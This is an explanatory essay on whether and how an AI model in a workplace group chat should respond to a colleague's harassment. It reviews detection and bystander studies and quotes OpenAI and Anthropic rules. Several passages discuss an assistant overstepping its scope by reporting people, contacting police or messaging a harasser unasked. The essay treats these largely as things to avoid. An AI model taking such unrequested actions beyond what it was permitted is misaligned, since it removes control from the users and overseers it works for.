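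Lu and colleagues first tried to find the harassment automatically. A language model read each message and the 50 before it, and a second pass checked the messages flagged by the first. Of 7,525 messages that people had labelled, 40 were harassment. The system caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged 109 others. A standard toxicity detector caught 13 and wrongly flagged 135, so reading the earlier messages probably helped.

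An assistant that posted a public rebuke at every flag would still have made more than four wrong accusations for every correct one. The system mostly missed indirect harassment, which is the kind Colin writes. People found the task hard too. Two labellers agreed on 97% of messages, but mainly because almost none of them were harassment. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.11, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

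The researchers then had the model draft replies that the adolescents could have sent. In one step it chose a strategy, such as warning the harasser of consequences or appealing to empathy, and in another it wrote one or two short messages in a teenager's style. Three evaluators compared the drafts in 100 cases with what the adolescents had actually done, without knowing which was which. They found the drafts more helpful in about 80% of cases but nearly always found the adolescents' own replies more natural.

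The 80% is less solid than it looks.

- Only 41 messages in the labelled data were harassment, so at least 59 of the 100 cases came from the automatic system. If 18% of those were genuine, as in the test, only about half of the cases involved harassment at all.
- The evaluators disagreed a great deal at first. Their agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.98 after four meetings to settle differences, so the final answers are close to one joint opinion.
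- Lu and colleagues give a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points, which seems to count every rating as independent evidence. With 100 cases and one joint opinion on each, it would be about eight points.

Nobody sent any of the drafts, so the study can't show whether they would have calmed a harasser or comforted a target. Lu and colleagues call the idea "synthetic buffering", meaning that the software takes on some of the strain of writing a reply while upset. That could be a relief, but the target still has to reply, and Marta has already done so. Her message to Colin was short, polite and clear, and a better-written one might not have worked better.

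### Whether people leave it to the machine

If an assistant objects to Colin, Ruth may feel that somebody has dealt with the problem. Diffusion of responsibility requires only another witness who might act, and software could count as one. Wang and colleagues named four kinds of reaction in the interviews with Civilbot's participants.

| Name | What the participant thought | Effect on speaking up |
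|---|---|---|
| Guidance | It answered well, so I can join in | More likely |
| Substitution | It answered well, so I don't need to | Less likely |
| Negative modelling | It answered badly, so I would probably fail too | Less likely |
| Reverse motivation | It answered badly, so I should correct it | More likely |

A better reply therefore doesn't reliably get more people to join in. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect of a poor reply depends on the witness's confidence, because someone who knows the subject wants to fix the reply, while someone who doesn't may conclude that the task is too hard.

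Nobody knows how common each reaction is. Participants' confidence and willingness to join in rose slightly on average after Civilbot's replies, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the rise could be due to chance. The style of the reply made no significant difference to either measure. This is weak evidence that style doesn't matter, because the researchers appear to have analysed 416 ratings from 52 people as if each rating came from a different person, which usually makes real differences harder to find.

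The seizure experiment showed that interviews are also a poor way to detect diffusion of responsibility. Participants in the Civilbot study might likewise overlook or misdescribe its influence on them.

The size of the effect would matter to Marta. As an invented example, suppose that only Anil and Ruth might realistically object and that each has a 25% chance of doing so, which makes the chance that at least one objects 44%. If an objection from the assistant cut each person's chance to 15%, the combined chance would fall to 28%. If it raised each person's chance to 35%, the combined chance would rise to 58%. Marta would see the assistant's objection either way, but if it made her colleagues less likely to object, she would be less likely to see an objection from one of them.

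Substitution isn't always a loss. Several participants said they would "like" a reply opposing the hateful post, because it let them show disapproval without a confrontation. Anil could do the same by adding a thumbs-up to the assistant's message. Marta can currently see only two laughing faces, and a thumbs-up would show her that at least one colleague disagreed.

Of these experiments, only EmojiGen measured felt responsibility directly. People with the tool scored 0.42 points higher on the seven-point scale than people without it, though the published figures suggest the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 lower to 0.97 higher. So help with drafting doesn't seem to make people feel much less responsible. This is less reassuring about assistants that speak for themselves than about tools, because a tool that waits for Ruth to press a button leaves the decision with her,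 and she has little reason to expect it to object on its own.

Qin and colleagues also found that participants who felt more responsible wrote more supportive comments, while those who felt more confident confronted bullies more. If an assistant did weaken people's sense of responsibility, Marta might lose private support before she lost people who would defend her publicly. That is speculative, because the finding is a correlation within one experiment.

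Software can also be designed to make witnesses feel more responsible. Qin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by DiFranzo and colleagues in which making the size of the audience more visible led people to report more abuse. Such designs have done little, however, to get people to confront bullies. Wang and colleagues cite a design that tells others when a bystander has seen bullying. An assistant that announced "Anil and Ruth have read this" might shame them into replying, but it would also make everyone wary of opening the chat.

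Every participant in the Civilbot experiment saw a reply every time, so it can't show designers what participants would have done without a bot, or with one that stayed silent. The silent case may be the more common one in real chats. If members believe that the assistant watches for harassment, they may take its silence as a judgement that nothing is wrong, or wait for it to act. That belief would usually be mistaken, because most of today's assistants read only the messages that people share with them.

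An experiment could separate these effects by staging the same insult in chats with no assistant, a silent assistant, and an assistant that objects. The researchers would record who spoke up and ask the witnesses how responsible they had felt. They should also stage a second insult a few days later, because people may rely on the assistant more after seeing it step in.

### Public, private or through a colleague

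An assistant that decides to act must also choose who reads its message. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (2022), Do and colleagues studied 42 groups and compared messages that a chat agent posted publicly, sent privately or passed on through another member. The agent was trying to draw out members who had contributed little, and the study did not involve harassment.

The comparison is still useful for harassment because the same three routes exist. In both cases, a public message shows the whole group that the agent has singled someone out, and a private one spares that person embarrassment. But a quiet member hasn't harmed anyone, so the others lose nothing if the nudge is private. In a harassment case, if the assistant wrote only to Colin, then Marta and the other bystanders would still see no response. So a designer can't use a result about which route gets people talking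 to determine which route would protect a target.

| Who receives the message | What Marta sees | What the other bystanders see | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | An objection | An objection | Colin loses face, and the group starts discussing Marta |
| Colin | Nothing | Nothing | The silence still looks like approval |
| Marta | An offer of help | Nothing | She is embarrassed that the assistant noticed |
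| Ruth | Nothing, unless Ruth acts | Nothing, unless Ruth acts | Ruth ignores it or feels watched |

Evidence about private messages to the harasser comes mostly from public sites. In Foote and colleagues' trial, private conversations with a chatbot had no detectable effect on offenders' later behaviour. Qin and colleagues also describe Chillbot, a tool on the chat service Discord that passes on anonymous feedback from moderators to members, as effective at shaping norms without deleting posts or punishing anybody. A human moderator judges the message and Chillbot only delivers the feedback, so nobody has to rely on a detector that is wrong four times out of five. In a group of six, the feedback wouldn't stay anonymous.

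A private message to Marta could offer a draft, as in Lu and colleagues' study, or ask what she wants. Kind private messages can embarrass a target, as one told Davidovic and colleagues. A message from an assistant might be easier to bear because software can't pity her, or harder if she hadn't realised it was reading the thread. These experiments didn't test either possibility.

Asking a colleague to step in combines most naturally with drafting. The assistant could ask Ruth privately whether Colin's message seemed all right to her, and offer to help her reply. She knows whether Colin and Marta have joked like this for years, so a false alarm would lead to one slightly awkward private message instead of a public accusation. If Ruth did speak up, Marta would hear from a colleague.

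EmojiGen's results show that people with a draft at hand confront bullies more often, but the participants had come across the abuse themselves and chose to open the tool. If Ruth gets a prompt she didn't ask for, she will know that the assistant has picked her out, and she may resent that. She could also decide that if the software has noticed the problem, it can deal with Colin itself.

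## Choosing a tactic for an AI in a shared chat

Ruth added the assistant to Marta's chat to keep a task list. Nobody asked it to watch how the members treat each other, so even a private message to Ruth about Colin would go beyond its job. Whether it should send one anyway depends partly on the rules its developer wrote for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their assistants.

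### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has revised it twice since the October 2025 edition. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. It may not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism, and neither users nor companies that build on the model can switch this rule off. An employer could probably still ask an assistant to flag harassment, since the assistant would then be following an instruction. But Ruth installed her assistant for a task list, and nobody has told it to flag harassment.

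The assistant must also stay within a scope that it and the user both understand, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would help, it should tell the user and ask for approval. For example, it could ask Ruth whether she wants it to do anything about Colin's messages, but it couldn't act until she agreed.

OpenAI also says that if a user describes a difficult situation with a peer, the model can suggest ways to handle it but must never message the peer on its own. This rule is hard to apply in a group chat, because Colin is Marta's peer but also uses the same assistant and is already in the conversation.

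Groups also complicate how OpenAI settles conflicting instructions. Its own rules outrank a developer's, a developer's outrank a user's, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. The last rule works when one person changes her mind, but applied literally to a group of six, it would let Colin cancel Marta's request by posting after her. The model is also supposed to consider what users and third parties would plausibly want, which should prevent this. A developer building for groups would still do better to add a rule that one member can't withdraw another's request about how people treat her.

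OpenAI has different rules on outside reporting for the model and for the company. In one of its examples, a user is frightened because somebody won't leave the area outside their home. The model should tell the user to call the emergency services, and a reply saying that it is contacting the police counts as "Overstepping". The company, however, runs automated monitoring and, after human review, may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

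ChatGPT was designed to hold back in its group chats, which OpenAI has since retired. TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* reported that if two people argued about where to have dinner, ChatGPT would stay out of it unless somebody brought it in.

Anthropic relies less on specific rules. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude has to apply broad principles to situations nobody foresaw, where rigid rules can work badly. Anthropic keeps fixed prohibitions for especially high-stakes behaviour. Mimicking a colleague's accent seems far below that level, so Claude would presumably use judgement in responding to Colin. That suits a case in which one earlier message changes what a joke means, but it also makes Claude harder for Marta to predict. Anthropic accepts that specific rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test.

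Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour. Anthropic gives a similar warning in *Claude's constitution*.

### Direct: refusing and objecting

The safest direct intervention for an assistant is refusing to take part. If Colin asks it to write a line in Marta's accent, he has addressed it, so it doesn't have to detect a problem in other people's conversation. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user wants new ways to taunt a gay schoolmate, and the model should decline and offer jokes that don't put anyone down. In a group chat, Marta and the others would see the refusal, so it would also work as an objection.

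Colin could disguise the request by asking for a phonetic transcript of the voice note. That might be innocent before Marta tells him to stop, but not after. He could also claim that everyone enjoys the joke. OpenAI says a model should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it, but in a group only the person being roasted should be able to give that permission.

An unprompted objection is riskier. In its favour, people confronted over a prejudiced remark usually show less bias afterwards, and feedback from a computer worked about as well as feedback from a person. But in the large Reddit trial, insults did not clearly fall after automated replies, and nobody has measured whether harassers punish the target later.

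Wording can reduce the risk. The assistant can write "Marta asked yesterday for people not to do this", which everyone can check by scrolling up, rather than "That's racist", which is a judgement Colin can dispute. If it turns out that the two of them were sharing a joke, the assistant will have posted an unnecessary reminder but won't have called anyone a bigot. It should also post the reminder only once. Hemphill and colleagues limited their bots to one reply in each thread, however many insults the thread contained, and a chat of six people needs that limit even more.

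### Distract: changing the subject

Distraction seems to suit an assistant that keeps a task list. It usually has a real question to ask about a task, such as the banners, so it doesn't have to invent one. If it has misread a friendly joke, nobody is likely to notice the mistake. Bystanders who used distraction also reported better reactions than those who confronted someone.

The drawback of asking a question to change the subject is that others may become more inclined to ignore the abuse, as onlookers did in one experiment. An assistant could have a stronger effect, because members who know it reads the thread may assume it would have objected if anything were wrong.

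A question about the printer may end an awkward moment if the assistant asks it before Marta has objected. If the assistant asks it right after she has written "Please don't do that", the question pushes her message up the screen, and she could reasonably think the assistant was covering for Colin. If the assistant changed the subject every time Colin mimicked her, she would be in a chat where nobody ever objected to it.

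Routine posts can do the same damage by accident. A designer could prevent this by having the assistant pause them for a while whenever one member asks another to stop doing something. The assistant wouldn't need to judge who was right.

### Delegate: telling somebody else

An assistant that delegates needs a recipient with a right to know. Unlike a public forum, Marta's chat has no moderator. Her manager isn't a member, and the six colleagues wrote their messages for each other. Forwarding the thread would also reveal who laughed. OpenAI tells its models to treat unlabelled material as confidential when in doubt. Before sending private information to an outside party, the models should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the user's request covers sending it.

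ChatGPT users can choose a trusted contact in advance. OpenAI can later notify that person and ask them to reach out to the user. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells recipients in the notice that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe and that its systems may have misread the conversation.

A workplace could copy most of this. The company would name a contact when it added the assistant, and the assistant would tell members in its first post who the contact was and what it might pass on. But a ChatGPT user chooses who hears about her own troubles, whereas a report on Marta's chat would also concern Colin, Jess and Tom. All six members would need to know about the arrangement, though Colin shouldn't be able to veto it.

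Even a legitimate recipient can start a process that Marta never chose, so it's usually better to leave the sending to her. The assistant can tell her who handles complaints and help her write down what happened, with dates. OpenAI's approach to teenagers is similar. In December 2025, it added that when there is a credible risk, its models should encourage users aged 13 to 17 to involve parents or other trusted adults, which still leaves it to the teenager to tell them.

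### Delay: checking in with the target

Checking in with Marta afterwards requires a private channel, and few of today's assistants are designed to start a private conversation about something that happened in a group. An assistant that could do this should avoid pity, because some targets find sympathetic messages embarrassing and people in the Civilbot experiment disliked emotional language from a machine. It could write, "Colin did it again. I can remind him what you asked, help you write to someone, or leave it."

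The group could lose trust in the assistant if it messages members secretly. If Colin learns that it wrote to Marta about him, he may wonder what it has told Jess or the manager, and so may Anil, who did nothing to Marta. When it joins, the assistant should therefore tell the group that it may write to members privately, that they can write to it, and that it won't repeat their messages in the group.

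The assistant also has to keep confidences afterwards. If Marta tells it that she is thinking of leaving the project, it must not include that in the task list. If she asks only for advice, it shouldn't then post to Colin.

### Reasons to stay quiet

The most basic objection to an assistant intervening is that nobody asked it to. People who accepted a task-list tool didn't agree to have it comment on their manners. That is a good argument against speaking up by default, but a weak one when the group has asked for it. Members could decide whether they want this when they add the assistant, before there is a particular joke to argue about.

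The assistant also lacks context. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows a user's full situation. But Ruth may not know everything about Colin and Marta either, and sometimes the thread contains enough context, as when Marta wrote that she didn't like it.

The surveillance objection is harder to answer, because an assistant can catch harassment only by reading everything else too. In the teenagers' private messages that Lu and colleagues had people label, about one in 190 was harassment, so a detector would read nearly 190 other messages for each case it found. An assistant with access to the whole thread already reads those messages for other purposes, but using them to judge people's conduct is a further step. The group could limit the intrusion by forbidding the assistant to keep a record of each member's behaviour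 or to send anyone a summary of it.

People may also leave it to the AI to intervene, as some of Civilbot's participants were inclined to do. An assistant that waits for people to respond, or offers Ruth a draft, should do less damage than one that always responds first. But members may wait for it if they learn that it steps in after an hour.

### Reasons to speak

Other people may take silence for consent. Hemphill and colleagues go so far as to write that ignoring insulting behaviour implicitly condones it.

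Silence from software may not suggest approval the way a person's silence can. Members probably won't read much into the silence of an assistant that only posts a weekly list. But if an assistant jokes with the group and comments on half the messages, they would be more likely to notice if it ignored Colin. The argument for speaking is therefore stronger for a talkative assistant, and a vendor could weaken it by making the assistant less talkative.

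An assistant also doesn't have to fear injury or dread four weeks of working beside Colin, but he could still take out his resentment on Marta or Ruth. Fear makes human witnesses too timid, but it also makes them think about what happens next. A developer has to build that caution into the assistant.

### How often a detector would be wrong

The weight these arguments deserve depends on how often the assistant is right. For example, the classifier that Hemphill and colleagues trained caught 60% of the insults in their test and wrongly flagged 8% of the other comments. Of the comments it flagged, 88% were insults, which sounds good enough for a bot that answers people in public.

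But 272 of the 547 test comments were insults. Real conversations contain far fewer, and the rarer insults are, the more of the flags come from harmless messages. If *p* is the share of messages that are insults, the share of flags that are correct is

0.60*p* ÷ (0.60*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*))

| Messages that are insults | Insults flagged, per 10,000 messages | Other messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
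|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 400 | 88% |
| 10% | 600 | 720 | 45% |
| 1% | 60 | 792 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 799 | 0.7% |

If one message in a hundred were an insult, the classifier would wrongly flag about 13 messages for every insult it caught. On a day when Marta's colleagues exchanged 80 harmless messages about banners, it would raise six false alarms.

Hemphill and colleagues added a second filter, which required the insulting word to be aimed at "you", but published no accuracy figure for the two steps together, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often the Reddit bots replied to the wrong comment. If 1% of comments were insults, the filter would have to remove about 92% of the false flags, without losing any real insults, for half of the remaining flags to be correct. To get back to 88% correct, it would have to remove about 99% of them. The filter may have been that strict, but it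 would still keep flags on friends who swear at each other.

Context from earlier messages helps. Lu and colleagues' system used it and flagged only about 1.5% of harmless messages, which would be roughly one a day in Marta's chat. But harassment was so rare that only 18% of the system's flags were correct. To be right half the time on the same messages, while still catching 60% of the harassment, it would have had to flag no more than about three in a thousand harmless messages. Newer models may manage that, but a developer should show it on ordinary conversations, not on a test set that is half insults.

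Both detectors also missed about 40% of what they were looking for, so their silence would be poor evidence that a message was acceptable.

### An illustrative rule for when to speak

How sure an assistant needs to be depends on what it plans to do. The rule below is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Let *q* be the probability that the message is harassment and *B* the benefit of responding if it is. *E* is the expected harm from escalation, and *F* is the cost of responding when there was no harassment. Compared with silence, responding gains *B* − *E* if the message is harassment and loses *F* if it isn't. So it's worth responding when *q*(*B* − *E*) is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, which rearranges to

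*q* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *B* − *E*)

This works only if *B* is greater than *E*. If a response would do the target more harm than good, the assistant shouldn't make it, no matter how certain it is. The numbers below are invented and use arbitrary units.

| | Public rebuke | Distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if it is harassment (*B*) | 10 | 4 |
| Expected escalation (*E*) | 4 | 1 |
| Cost if it isn't harassment (*F*) | 12 | 1 |
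| Respond if *q* is above | 12 ÷ 18 = 67% | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |

A rebuke does more good than a milder response when it is deserved, but a mistaken rebuke does a lot of harm, so it needs much stronger evidence. A flag that is correct 7% or even 18% of the time is not enough to justify either response.

The rule compares each response only with silence. The two responses can be compared with each other by their expected gain minus expected loss, which is 18*q* − 12 for the rebuke and 4*q* − 1 for the distraction. These are equal at *q* = 11 ÷ 14, or about 79%. With these numbers, the assistant should stay quiet when *q* is below 25%, change the subject when it is between 25% and 79%, and object when it is above 79%.

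Small changes in the situation shift these thresholds substantially. Replacing the rebuke with a factual reminder of Marta's request lowers the threshold from 67% to 40% if it cuts the cost of an error from 12 to 4. If Ruth has already objected, a rebuke from the assistant adds less, and halving its benefit to 5 raises the threshold to 92%. If Marta has just asked Colin to stop, changing the subject may do her more harm than good, which rules it out.

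The rule also involves a value judgement. Marta gets most of the benefit and bears most of the escalation, while a false accusation harms Colin, or Anil if the assistant misreads one of his jokes. Whoever picks the numbers decides how many wrongly accused colleagues are acceptable for each target who gets help. A vendor worried about losing customers would be tempted to set *F* very high. The rule also treats each alarm separately, although the tenth false alarm in a month does more harm than the first because by then people have stopped listening.

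### What the assistant should do about Colin

The right response depends on what the group set the assistant up to do.

| Setup | After Colin's first imitation | After his second, when Marta has asked him to stop |
|---|---|---|
| It sees only messages that mention it | Nothing | Nothing, unless somebody asks it for help |
| It reads the thread for the task list | Says nothing, and holds back routine posts once Marta objects | Privately asks Ruth whether she wants it to do anything, and offers her a draft |
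| It reads the thread, and members have agreed that it may comment on conduct | The same | Privately asks Marta what she wants, or posts one reminder if it has no private channel |

In all three setups, it should refuse to help Colin write another imitation.

The AI should say nothing about the first imitation, because one message spelled in an accent, with two laughing faces under it, could be an old joke between friends. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user leaves a pan on a lit stove during a video call. The model should say nothing when the user walks away and speak up when it sees dark smoke. That example concerns physical danger, but waiting for a clear signal also makes sense in the chat, where the signal is Marta's own objection.

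By the next morning, Colin has repeated something that Marta explicitly asked him to stop doing, so the probability that this is harassment may have risen to around 95%, which passes any threshold above. It is still unclear whether Marta wants help and who should give it.

An assistant that only has permission to keep the task list should ask Ruth, who set its scope. This response is weak because Ruth may be too nervous to say yes. If she declines, the assistant does nothing more, and Marta may get no help. A team that doesn't like this outcome can give the assistant wider permission in advance.

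With that permission, the assistant should ask Marta privately. If she doesn't answer, it should not raise the matter again, since she may want the joke to die down. Asking her in the group would be worse than not asking, because she would have to either look oversensitive or say she didn't mind.

An assistant without a private channel can't ask, so it has to choose between silence and a public message. It should first give people time to object, perhaps an hour. That figure is a guess, meant to let Anil check his phone while keeping the reply clearly about Colin's message. If nobody objects, the assistant could post, "Colin, Marta asked yesterday for people not to copy her voice notes. Please leave it there." This repeats Marta's request and makes no claim about Colin's motives. If Colin argues, the assistant shouldn't reply. If he copies her voice notes a third time, another reminder is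 unlikely to help, and the assistant should show Marta how to reach someone who can deal with him.

### If Colin threatens violence

Suppose Colin writes that he'll be waiting by Marta's car tonight. Rebuking him would be a bad choice, because Right To Be reserves direct intervention for cases in which the target is physically safe, and an argument might provoke him. The assistant should tell Marta how to reach building security and the emergency services, privately if it can. If it can only post in the group, it should give the advice there, even though Colin will see it, because not warning her would be worse.

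The assistant shouldn't normally call the police itself. Colleagues write "I'll kill you if you change that banner again" without meaning it, and a police visit is a far more serious mistake than an unnecessary warning. But Marta may not have seen the message, unlike the frightened user in OpenAI's example, who is present and can phone for help. So the assistant should ask one person by name, such as Ruth, to find out where Marta is and phone for help if necessary, since a request to everyone is easier to ignore. If the company has named an emergency contact, the assistant should alert that person without waiting for Marta's permission.

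### If Colin is the administrator

If Colin runs the chat, delegating to the administrator would send the report to Colin himself. He may also be able to remove Marta or the assistant. The company therefore has to choose a contact outside the chat, whom Colin doesn't supervise, before there is a complaint.

Colin could also instruct the assistant not to comment on jokes. Under OpenAI's rules, it should probably stay quiet in the group, because that instruction is an ordinary limit on its job. But he couldn't order it to write demeaning material about people of Marta's origin if that counts as hateful content about a protected group, because OpenAI doesn't let anyone override its ban on such content.

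Marta should be careful about confiding in the assistant here, because administrators can read the memory of a tool like Claude Tag. An assistant that might expose her this way should warn her before she writes anything and suggest that she contact the manager through another channel.

### If Marta asks the assistant to stay out

If Marta writes, "Please leave it, I'll deal with him myself," the assistant should stop, even if it's certain that Colin is harassing her, because she knows him and will bear most of the consequences. Her request lowers the benefit of speaking (*B*) and probably raises the expected escalation (*E*), so *B* may no longer exceed *E*.

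Marta's request covers only the assistant's comments on her behalf. The assistant can still refuse to help Colin with the next imitation, respond to a threat to her safety, or speak up for Anil if Colin starts picking on him next week. Ruth can still say something too, though it would be better if she asked Marta first.

Marta may have written it only because Colin was reading. If the assistant can message her privately, it can ask once whether she meant it, and then accept her answer.
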